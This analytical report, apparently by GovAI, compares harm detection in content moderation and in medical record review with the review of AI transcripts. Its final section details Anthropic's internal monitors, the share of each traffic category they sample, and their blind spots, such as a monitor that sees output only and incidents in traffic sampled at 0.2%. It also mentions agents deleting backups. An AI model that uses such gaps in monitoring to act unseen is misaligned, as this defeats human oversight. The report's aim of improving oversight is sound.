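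Business customers, such as a bank, could review their own transcripts. If 100 customers each had trained staff read 300 random transcripts and report only the number of harms, the developer would learn the results of 30,000 readings without seeing any transcripts. If the staff found no harms, and each customer's share of the sample matched its share of the traffic, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the rate of harm across those customers. The developer would have to trust that they all applied the same definition of harm and reported honestly, including when their own employees were responsible.

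Volunteers can give researchers access to the most personal conversations. The chat logs that 19 people shared with Moore and colleagues showed in detail how delusions can develop over months of conversation, which redacted fragments would not show. But these people took part because they had reported psychological harm, so researchers can't use their logs to estimate how common such harm is. A randomly chosen panel would give a better estimate, although some people would refuse to join and others would behave differently once they knew someone was reading.

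Like any clustered sample, a panel also provides less information than its number of transcripts suggests. If 1,000 volunteers each had ten conversations a day, they would produce 3.65 million transcripts in a year. But for harms that come from a few unusual users, the relevant sample size is 1,000, and finding no harm would only show that fewer than about 0.3% of people are such users. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even if the panel were random, as many as about 2.7 million of them could still be such users.

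## What has content moderation shown about how much review finds?

Social media platforms review huge amounts of material, and because most of it is public, privacy rules hide less of the evidence than they do with AI transcripts. Several platforms publish estimates of what they missed. Their record shows which measures of review are informative and which are easy to misread.

### Measuring what people saw

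Facebook's main measure is *prevalence*, which on social media usually means the share of views, not posts, that go to content that breaks the rules. Facebook (2019) explains that it samples views and labels the content in them, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The company compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A harmful view counts whether the company missed the post, found it too late, or reviewed it and left it up by mistake. Prevalence therefore includes harm from posts that were never flagged, which a count of removed posts leaves out.

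YouTube's equivalent is the *violative view rate*. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company takes a sample of views, sends the videos to reviewers, and calculates the share of views that went to rule-breaking videos, excluding spam. The rate will rise if YouTube bans a new type of content, even if nothing else changes. Google hired Arnold Barnett of MIT to assess the statistics. Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) reports that Barnett found the method "thoroughly sensible" after reading company documents and interviewing its data scientists. His assessment supports the sampling design, but it can't show whether reviewers label videos correctly.

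Meta publishes its estimates as ranges. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and 0.14% to 0.15% on Instagram. If these are 95% intervals, a simple random sample would need about 3 million labelled views to give a range this narrow. Meta may need fewer, since it once released a tool for the kind of risk-weighted sampling that Pinterest uses.

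The ranges reflect only sampling error, and changes in labelling can affect the estimates much more. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase, which was far larger than the width of either range, to better reviewer training and workflow changes. Better training also raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

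Pinterest has had similar trouble. Dobi and colleagues say that labelling decisions and shifts in topic often cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does. When a figure jumps, they have the same items labelled again and ask experts to check those that affect the estimate most. Meta could have its new reviewers relabel an old sample and publish the difference. This would be particularly useful now, because Meta announced in March 2026 that AI tools would help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports.

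### Why the proactive rate is not recall

Platforms also publish how much content they remove, but these figures are a poor guide to harm. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that removals of hate speech can increase because there is more hate speech, because moderators are doing more, or because the policy has changed.

The *proactive rate*, which has caused more confusion, is the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 400, of which its own systems found 388 first. Recall is 4%, but the proactive rate is 97% because it excludes the 9,600 posts that the platform didn't remove.

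The proactive rate can improve as review gets worse. If the platform makes reporting harder and removes only four posts after user reports instead of 12, the proactive rate rises to 99% while recall falls slightly. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) describes a similar case at Facebook, which deliberately added obstacles to reporting, letting its AI tools find more posts before users did. An internal report said that "we may have moved the needle too far", and a spokesman said that Facebook had since removed some of the obstacles.

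### Facebook's hate speech figures

Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2020 that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). That figure leaves out any hate speech Facebook did not find. Rosen (2021), writing for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, reported that the proactive rate for hate speech was over 97% by October 2021, up from 23.6% when the company began to report it.

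Internal estimates of recall were much lower. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave thousands of copied internal documents to US regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which reprints the opening of the *Journal*'s report, quotes a senior engineer's 2019 estimate that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of views of hate speech. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3% to 5%, and at 0.6% for violence and incitement. Some documents count posts instead of views. One quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* says Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech people posted, and calls this "an optimistic estimate".

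Ars Technica reports that Facebook made such estimates by running its AI tools on a sample of posts and having people check the results. Such an estimate can be rough but still informative. If a sample contained 50 hateful posts and the tools had caught two, the 95% interval for recall would run from 0.5% to 14%, which would rule out the possibility that the tools caught most hate speech.

Low recall also weakens penalties for repeat offenders. In 2020 a Facebook data scientist noted that if the company missed 95% of hate speech, a group might commit 100 violations before it received the five strikes that triggered a penalty. At the same recall, an AI developer that suspends users after three confirmed violations would suspend them after an average of 60 actual violations.

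Facebook did not dispute that its systems missed a lot. Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". But he argued that removals were the wrong measure of success, because Facebook also showed probable hate speech to fewer people when it wasn't confident enough to delete it. A lower threshold for deletion would have removed more posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. He preferred prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to 0.05%.

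This is a reasonable defence of how Facebook treated borderline posts, but it doesn't establish high recall. A platform can have low prevalence without removing anything if hate speech is rare there or the ranking system rarely shows it. The three figures are compatible: hate speech made up a small share of views, Facebook removed little of it, and its own systems found nearly all of what it removed.

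### Error rates under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives the self-reported figures for five of the eight platforms in the paper.

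| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Like raw agreement between reviewers, it is a poor measure of how much review finds when harm is rare. YouTube's figures imply that about 1.1% of the content broke its rules, so a system that flagged nothing would have been about 99% accurate.

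The recall figures probably don't measure the same thing on each platform, since X is unlikely to catch 99% of violations while YouTube catches almost none. For example, a platform that calculates recall only from content somebody has already reviewed will leave out most of what it missed. Facebook's 52% combines all kinds of violation, so it doesn't show that recall for hate speech has risen tenfold since 2021. Automation's share of removals differs widely between kinds of violation. In the EU in the first half of 2025, it was 99% for spam, 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

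Other DSA data are also unreliable. Platforms must record each moderation decision in a public database, and the totals should match their reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its rules, excluding actions on ads, but the database contained only 170,000.

Errors also vary by language. On Facebook, the share of automated removals that the company later reversed ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Spanish at 20.6%. Meta warns that some errors are never reversed and that some reversed removals were not errors. A low rate could mean that the system works well in that language or that few of its speakers appeal. The rate also doesn't measure missed harm, which can vary even more. Facebook estimated in internal documents that it had acted on 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan, where it lacked a list of slurs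 in the local languages.

Appeals provide another check. In the same six months, EU users made about 2.25 million complaints about removed posts, and Facebook restored 786,000 posts in response, equivalent to 35% of the complaints. The proportion was 12% for hateful conduct and 94% for cybersecurity. People who complained that Facebook had left up a post they reported succeeded much less often, in about 10% of 1.9 million complaints.

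Independent reviewers disagree with platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews platforms' decisions under the DSA, covers a year of user disputes in its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned 52% of the removals it examined and 63% of the decisions to leave content up, including 1,006 of 1,433 cases about hate speech. These are not error rates for the platforms as a whole, because users choose which decisions to dispute. In 72% of all its decisions, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content for it to examine.

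Audits of prevalence have been narrower. A 2022 assessment of Meta's enforcement report covered controls over how the company collects, processes and reports its data (Meta, 2022). Such an audit can show that Meta followed its own procedures, but an auditor would have to relabel a sample to find out whether the labels were right.

### After Meta relaxed its enforcement

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would search mainly for illegal and severe violations and rely more on user reports for milder ones. It also began to require more confidence before removing content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and that 10% to 20% of those removals may have been mistakes.

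By the middle of 2025, Meta had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Some reduction was inevitable, because a company that removes less content will also remove less by mistake. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a fairer measure. Meta estimates it by labelling a sample of removed content. Two people may label an item, with a third to settle disagreements, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global precision figures, which were over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 they had reached about 91% and 92%, so roughly one removal in ten was still a mistake. Precision therefore improved much less than the 75% cut in mistakes suggests, although the figures cover different places and perhaps different content.

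Meta's removals and proactive rate both fell in many policy areas in early 2025, while the prevalence of most violations barely changed. Perhaps many of the removals Meta stopped making had been mistakes, or had involved posts that few people saw. But prevalence counts only posts that break the current rules. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that Meta's looser standards hide some of the harm because fewer posts count as violations.

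Violent and graphic content on Facebook was the main exception. Its measured prevalence more than tripled in 18 months, and Meta gave a different explanation for almost every change.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06%–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19%–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and workflow |
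| Q4 2025 | 0.15%–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20%–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta also attributed a rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Each explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the total increase came from the new policy.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger change when it studied abuse of American lawmakers. Threats rose about fourfold after the new policy, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. Both could be right, because comments aimed at a few hundred politicians make up a tiny part of all views on Facebook, and a threat that only its target reads adds almost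 nothing to prevalence.

### What each source of detection yields

The available data allow a rough comparison of how often content from each source turns out to break the rules or the law. The figures for notices and automated removals come from Facebook in the EU in 2025.

| Source | Share found to be violating |
|---|---|
| Random views, hate speech (2021) | 0.05% |
| Random views, violent content (2026) | 0.2% |
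| Users' legal notices | 19% |
| Trusted flaggers' notices | 79% |
| Automated removals | 96% |

Trusted flaggers are expert organisations approved by national regulators. Facebook acted on 317 of their 401 notices (79%). Meta could not assign another 339 notices to either Facebook or Instagram, and it acted on none of them. If all of those concerned Facebook, the share would fall to 43%. The 96% for automated removals is high partly because the system deletes only the content it rates as most likely to break the rules. The flags it sends to human reviewers are probably correct less often.

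A source whose reports are usually right may still find little harm. Trusted flaggers' notices led to 317 actions in six months, compared with about 127,000 from users' legal notices and 19 million automated removals. These counts don't measure the harm that every source missed, so a platform also needs to review a random sample, even though it will turn up little.

User reports can't replace that sample. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence at Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many harms go unreported, some users don't report harmful content they were looking for, and the rarest categories produce too few reports to track.

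### What carries over to AI transcripts

An AI developer can copy the basic method of drawing a random sample, labelling it and publishing an interval, and this will work for harms about as common as those on social media. But hate speech at 0.05% of views is 500 times as common as a harm that occurs in one conversation in a million. A random sample of 3 million transcripts would contain about three cases of the rarer harm, and finding three would give a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.9 per million.

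Weighting by views is less useful for AI, because most conversations are seen by only one person. An agent's permissions are a better guide to how much damage it could do.

Labelling AI transcripts will probably be harder than labelling social media posts. Nudity is easier to recognise than manipulation that develops over 50 messages, yet a change in training raised Instagram's figure for nudity by half. Platforms can automatically remove identical or near-identical copies of content they have already judged. The same method should help a developer find jailbreak prompts that users copy from each other, but it should help less with a model's replies, because the model writes most of them afresh.

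User reports are likely to reveal a smaller share of the harm in AI transcripts than on social media. A hateful post has readers who may object to it, and often a target who may do so too. Someone who gets instructions for a weapon from a chatbot has no reason to complain, a user whom the chatbot has deceived may not realise it, and a third party harmed by a conversation will usually never see it. Reports should work better for agents inside a company, where a colleague may notice, for example, that backups are missing.

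Outsiders can also check a platform without its help. Science Feedback (2026) measured the prevalence of misinformation on six platforms in four EU countries. If a platform doesn't supply a post it left up, Appeals Centre Europe can sometimes judge it from the user's link. Users can share their own AI conversations, but only the developer can draw a random sample of all users' conversations.

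## What has the review of medical records shown about how much it finds?

Doctors and nurses have searched patients' records for signs of harm since at least the 1970s. Their work resembles transcript review more closely than content moderation does, because the records are private and often long, the evidence of harm may take up only a few lines, and the reader has to judge whether the treatment or the illness caused a bad outcome.

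### The Harvard study

The best-known review of medical records is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) reported in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*. They drew a random sample of 31,429 records from the 2.7 million patients who left New York hospitals in 1984 and looked for *adverse events*. These were injuries caused by treatment rather than the disease that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge.

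The review had two stages, much like a monitor followed by human readers. Nurses and records analysts first checked each record against a list of warning signs. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a review of eight studies that used this method, includes unplanned readmissions and infections caught in hospital among its examples of these signs. Two doctors then read each flagged record independently and scored how confident they were that treatment had caused an injury. A supervising doctor settled disagreements.

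The screeners flagged 7,817 of the 30,195 records they could review, or about 26%. The doctors found roughly one adverse event for every six flagged records they read. After weighting the results, Brennan and colleagues estimated that adverse events occurred in 3.7% of hospital stays, and that negligence caused about 28% of these events. For the whole state, this meant about 98,600 adverse events in a year, nearly 14% of which ended in death.

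No doctor read the 22,378 records that the screeners did not flag. To check the screening, a supervisor repeated it on 1% of all records and found that the original screeners had a recall of 89%. The sample contained only about 300 records, of which perhaps 80 deserved a flag, so the true recall could plausibly have been anywhere from 80% to 95%. The supervisor also used the same list of signs as the screeners, so the check could not reveal injuries that left none of those signs.

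The researchers also returned to six hospitals to look for missing records. They found 154 of 326 and estimated that missing records had an adverse event rate of 2.5%, lower than the rate in the main sample.

### The Global Trigger Tool

The Harvard method takes up a lot of doctors' time. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, developed a cheaper one called the Global Trigger Tool. A *trigger* is a clue that harm may have occurred, and many triggers are traces of staff dealing with it. For example, a dose of vitamin K may mean that a patient had too much of a blood-thinning drug. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, set out the procedure:

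1. Every two weeks, the hospital randomly selects ten records of adult patients, which makes 20 a month. It waits until at least 30 days after discharge, so that reviewers can see whether the patient had to come back.
2. Two reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, each check all ten records separately and spend at most 20 minutes on each. They go straight to the sections where triggers usually appear, starting with the discharge codes and summary.
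3. When they find a trigger, they read the nearby notes to see whether treatment harmed the patient. A test result showing that blood is clotting too slowly doesn't count unless the patient also bled or bruised, for example.
4. They rate each harm on a five-level scale that runs from temporary harm needing treatment to death.
5. They agree on a joint list of harms. A doctor who has not reviewed the records discusses the list with them and makes the final decision.
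6. The hospital plots the number of harms per 1,000 patient-days and draws no conclusions until it has 12 points, which takes six months.

IHI introduced the time limit because early reviewers tended to choose thin records, which would have biased the sample. The limit makes reviewers miss some harms in thick records, and Griffin and Resar say the tool is not meant to find everything. The tool can still show a trend if reviewers miss about the same share every month. Griffin and Resar advise against using it to compare hospitals, because reviewers at different hospitals vary in skill.

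IHI's tool is widely used. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a 2025 systematic review, covers studies of more than 550,000 records from 932 hospitals, and three-quarters of those studies used the tool.

Twenty records a month is a small sample even for following a trend. Hospitals that use the tool typically find harm in about a third of admissions. If better care reduced this from 33% to 25%, a hospital would need about 500 records from before the change and 500 from after it, or just over two years of reviews for each period, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With six months of reviews for each period, it could reliably detect only a fall of about half or more.

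### What staff reports and billing codes missed

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues compared the trigger tool with voluntary staff reports and the government's Patient Safety Indicators on the same 795 patients at three large American hospitals. The indicators search the codes that hospitals assign at discharge for signs of certain complications. At one hospital, a separate team also examined each patient's entire file, so the researchers could estimate recall.

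| Method | Harms found, three hospitals | Recall of harmed patients, one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary staff reports | 4 | 0% |

The "ten times" in the title compares the trigger tool with the indicators. The tool found almost 90 times as many harms as staff reported.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. IHI partly funded the study, and all the authors had ties to IHI. More than half of the harms the tool found were in the mildest category. The tool found four fatal harms, no more than the indicators did. The paper's total of 393 harms is the sum of the three methods' counts, which is correct only if no two methods found the same harm. If so, there were eight fatal harms and the tool missed half of them. But only about nine patients in the sample died, so it seems more likely that the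 tool and the indicators found some of the same deaths and the paper counted them twice.

Other studies also found that reports and codes miss most harms. Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014) used the trigger tool at a large Texas hospital system and found that staff reports or the indicators would have revealed less than 5% of the harms in hospital. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review that found voluntary reports caught about 4%.

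Hospital staff have medical training and see their patients every day, and the hospitals in Classen and colleagues' study had invested heavily in safety. Their staff still reported little, so an AI developer should expect even less from its users' complaints.

### How the definition changes the rate

The trigger tool's typical figure, a third of admissions, is about nine times the Harvard study's 3.7%, but this doesn't mean that hospitals became nine times as dangerous. Classen and colleagues used a broader definition, which did not require a longer stay or a disability, and they point out that hospital patients had also become sicker since 1984.

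*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), a more recent study, shows how much the measured rate of harm depends on the definition. It used triggers and record review on 2,809 random admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses identified possible harms and doctors confirmed them. At least one adverse event occurred in 23.6% of admissions, at least one preventable event in 6.8%, and at least one event that was both preventable and serious in 1.0%. All three rates come from the same records, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. An AI developer's harm rate could vary as widely depending on how it defines harm, so readers need the definition to interpret the rate.

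### Language models as chart readers

Language models can now do much of the screening. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review from December 2025, describes a system that looked for side effects of cancer treatment in the charts of about 9,000 patients. The system cut the time needed from about nine weeks to ten minutes.

In another comparison covered by the review, language models had a recall of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but only about 15% of their flags were correct. Precision was low because the events were rare; the figures imply that only about 1.1% of the hospital visits involved one. The review recommends using the models to decide which records people should read, and not to make the final judgment.

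Some of the evidence involves older models. In a test at two American hospitals, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had F1 scores of only 0.56 to 0.59 for identifying side effects per patient. Newer models would probably do better. The number of studies is growing quickly, and *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) found 83 on adverse drug reactions alone.

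### When totals match but cases differ

In the Harvard study, a second team re-read 318 flagged records from two hospitals. The original reviewers found negligence in 13 of them and the second team found it in 16, but the two teams agreed on only four. Raw agreement was 93% and kappa was 0.24. They agreed better on whether an adverse event had occurred, with a kappa of 0.61.

Brennan and colleagues took the similar totals as a sign that their overall estimates were accurate. But totals can match even when reviewers are often wrong about individual cases. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 deaths were avoidable, and that a reviewer recognises half of them but wrongly blames the hospital for 2% of the other 970. The reviewer will report 15 real cases and about 19 false ones. The total of 34 is close to the true 30, although most of the reported cases are wrong. A second reviewer with the same error rates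 would also report about 34, but if their mistakes were unrelated, the two would share only about eight cases.

The total is nearly right in this example only because the false alarms happen to offset the missed cases. If just five deaths were avoidable, the same reviewer would report about 22. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) warned that ignoring this kind of error can seriously distort estimates of preventable deaths. Most of these estimates rely on one to three doctors per case.

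In 2001, Hayward and Hofer had doctors review 111 deaths at seven hospitals for military veterans, according to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*. The doctors rated 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable, but when one reviewer blamed an error, most of the others usually disagreed. A critique published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), suggested that some reviewers may have unconsciously wanted to show that hospitals were safer than people said. It also noted that the 6% was close to the Harvard study's 8%. As in the example, though, similar totals don't show that the reviewers picked out the right deaths.

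Reviewers who use the trigger tool agree more often. The Estonian study cites a systematic review that found an average kappa of 0.65. The higher agreement may be partly because IHI tells reviewers not to consider whether the harm was preventable, which doctors disagree about most.

For preventable deaths, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found kappas of 0.10 to 0.50 for a single review. They calculated that with a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of the same death before it could rely on the result for a high-stakes decision, such as imposing sanctions. A standard formula gives similar numbers. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

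k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

When r is 0.35, averaging eight reviews gives a reliability of 0.81, and averaging 17 gives 0.90. Few organisations will pay for that many reviews, so review is often more useful for estimating rates and finding patterns than for assigning blame in a single case.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened. In one of the Harvard study's examples, a doctor examined part of the bowel of a man with rectal bleeding, found nothing and reassured him. Twenty-two months later, the man had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers judged his care substandard, and they may have been right, but they knew about the cancer when they read about the first examination. They also had no reason to look at other patients who had the same symptom and the same limited examination and turned out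 to be healthy.

Reviewers may also judge the same decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. The Harvard reviewers blamed negligence for 22% of the adverse events from which patients recovered within a month, and for 51% of those that ended in death. Negligent care may cause worse injuries, or doctors may judge their colleagues more harshly when a patient has died. The study can't distinguish these explanations because the reviewers always knew what had happened.

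The same bias could affect judgements about AI agents. If a reviewer knows that an agent deleted the only copy of a backup, a vague instruction 200 steps earlier may look like an obvious warning. A developer could get a fairer judgement of whether the agent acted unreasonably by showing reviewers the transcript up to the deletion, mixed with similar transcripts that ended well, and asking what the agent should do next. Reviewers who are searching for harm still need to see how the transcript ends.

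### Why small samples could not rank English hospitals

In 2015 the British government planned to rank English hospitals by their rates of avoidable death, based on reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues had already carried out a larger review, described in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015). They recruited 67 experienced doctors to read the records of 100 randomly selected deaths at each of 34 trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. The doctors judged that 123 of the 3,400 deaths, or 3.6%, were more likely than not avoidable. They rated only four as definitely avoidable.

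An average of 3.6 avoidable deaths per trust is too few to rank the trusts. If all 34 had the same underlying rate, we would still expect about one to have no avoidable deaths in its sample and about one to have eight or more. The reviewers' judgements were also unreliable, with a kappa of 0.45.

Hogan and colleagues also compared their results with hospitals' standardised mortality ratios, which divide the number of deaths by the number expected for patients of that kind. A ten-point rise in the ratio was associated with a rise of only 0.3 percentage points in the share of deaths that were avoidable, and the confidence interval included zero. Even this weak association may be overstated, because reviewers could have known a trust's reputation and judged its deaths accordingly.

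The government's plan would have produced much less information about each hospital. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) explained in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* that 2,000 reviews spread over about 160 hospitals would find, on average, fewer than one avoidable death at each. Even if an unrealistically good algorithm could select deaths of which half were avoidable, with 13 reviews per hospital the worst-ranked hospitals would appear to have 5.5 times as many avoidable deaths as the best-ranked when all were equally safe. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues later estimated that distinguishing hospitals reliably could take 200 to 300 reviews at each, or 32,000 to 48,000 nationally.

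Abel and Lyratzopoulos also objected to counting only the deaths that reviewers considered more than 50% likely to be avoidable. If 100 deaths each had a 20% chance of being avoidable, we would expect about 20 avoidable deaths, but this method would count none. The objection matters less in Hogan and colleagues' data. If we assign rough probabilities of 15%, 35%, 60%, 80% and 100% to the reviewers' five grades of avoidability, the expected number of avoidable deaths is about 137, not far from the 123 they reported.

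An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it ranked its products or models by reading 100 transcripts from each. If a harm appeared in only a few per cent of transcripts, the ranking would mostly reflect chance.

### Has review made hospitals safer?

The most encouraging figures come from Missouri Baptist Medical Center in St. Louis, which began using the trigger tool in 2003. Griffin and Resar report that the hospital's rate fell from over 90 harms per 1,000 patient-days in 2004 to 20.5 in 2007, then rose to 31 in 2008. The fall was probably not due to chance, because with 240 records a year and stays of about five days, reviewers would have found roughly 25 harms in 2007, compared with more than 100 in 2004.

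The same people reviewed the records throughout, so a change of staff can't explain the fall, though a gradual change in what they counted as harm might. Most of the fall happened in a single year, and there was no comparison hospital. IHI also chose this example for a guide to its own tool.

Reviews have led to specific improvements. At one Illinois hospital, reviewers noticed that patients on the blood thinner warfarin kept returning after discharge, and the hospital set up a clinic to manage their treatment. The clinic plausibly prevented some bleeding, but Griffin and Resar give no figures.

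Classen and colleagues cite a study of North Carolina hospitals where the rate of harm was high and did not change over time, despite notable efforts to improve safety. The three hospitals they studied themselves all had well-established safety programmes, yet a third of admissions involved harm.

Hogan and colleagues found that the share of deaths judged avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13, but they list better care as only one of five possible reasons. Patients appeared sicker in the later period, which made their deaths seem less avoidable. Orders not to resuscitate were more visible in the records, the wording of the main question had changed slightly, and doctors may have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues. The two periods also covered different trusts. Meta had a similar problem when changes in reviewer training affected its estimates of harmful content.

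Hospitals seem to have reduced some harms. The Hospitalist mentions several reports that infections caught in hospital have fallen, but the researchers behind the Massachusetts study say that other harms, such as drug reactions, are harder to track. None of this evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to review their records or not. The evidence that record review makes patients safer is therefore weak, although there is good evidence that it finds harm that other methods miss.

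### The same sample for rarer harms

The trigger tool can work with 20 records a month because harm in hospitals is common. The table uses the rates from the Massachusetts study and adds a harm that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts. It assumes that reviewers recognise every harm in the sample.

| Type of harm | Rate | Average number of cases in 20 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | 23.6% | 4.7 | 99.5% |
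| Preventable | 6.8% | 1.4 | 76% |
| Preventable and serious | 1.0% | 0.2 | 18% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 0.02% |

If one transcript in 100,000 contained a case, reviewers would wait an average of 5,000 months, or more than 400 years, to see their first. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one each month, they would have to read about 300,000 transcripts a month. At 20 minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours a month, or 200,000 with the two reviewers the tool requires.

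AI developers may find triggers more useful than the sample size. A monitor could search the whole log for signs that someone was repairing damage, such as an agent restoring files from a backup or a user asking it to undo its last step. This could reveal kinds of harm that nobody had thought to describe to the monitor, but it would miss harms that nobody noticed or tried to repair. The repair may also be missing from the log, because an engineer might fix an agent's mistake a week later on a different system, whereas vitamin K usually appears in the same medical record as the bleeding that led to it.

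Hospital reviewers also can't find what staff never wrote down. Classen and colleagues note that, for this reason, researchers who observe care directly find more harm than those who read records afterwards. The trigger tool's recall of 94.9% therefore applies only to documented harm, and its recall of all harm must be lower. Brennan and colleagues likewise considered records a poor source of information about negligence that injured nobody.

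AI transcripts are better in this respect, because a logging system can record every tool call whether or not the agent mentions it. But they usually contain less about the consequences. A hospital record covers the patient at least until discharge, while a chatbot transcript ends when the user stops typing, often before they have acted on the advice.

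## What have AI developers' reviews of their own logs caught and missed?

GovAI knows of only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about their offline monitoring. Most of the evidence therefore comes from their risk reports and accounts of incidents. The accounts of incidents are more useful because each involves something real that a monitor caught or missed.

### How Anthropic chooses what to read

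Two AI models monitor how Anthropic's employees use its systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes them in an appendix, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists how much of each kind of traffic they read. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only what the monitored model wrote, while Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt the model was responding to.

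The last column of the table is one divided by the sampling fraction.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share read | Average number of harms up to the first one selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% | 1 |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 20 |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 4 |
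| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 500 |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 5,000 |

In cases like the deleted backups, a monitor that receives only the agent's output might find an ordinary delete command, because the instruction to leave the folder alone was in the prompt. About half of the text from agent software goes to the monitor that receives both the prompt and the output.

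Anthropic reads high-impact tool calls at 1,250 times the rate of the lowest category. This is a sensible use of what it knows about possible damage, but it depends on predicting correctly where the damage will occur. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

The effect of this rate depends on the unit of sampling. If Anthropic samples whole runs, a single harmful run has a 1 in 500 chance of being selected. If it samples individual calls, a run with 1,000 calls has an 86% chance of having at least one selected, but a selected call may look harmless on its own.

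A second stage then filters out likely false alarms and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems. They read about 2,600 runs a year, all chosen because they looked suspicious, so they can find cases but can't estimate from these runs how often harm occurs.

Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag seeded attack transcripts. GovAI objects that Anthropic has not published how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage, so the published figure is only an upper limit on the share of seeded attacks that reach a person.

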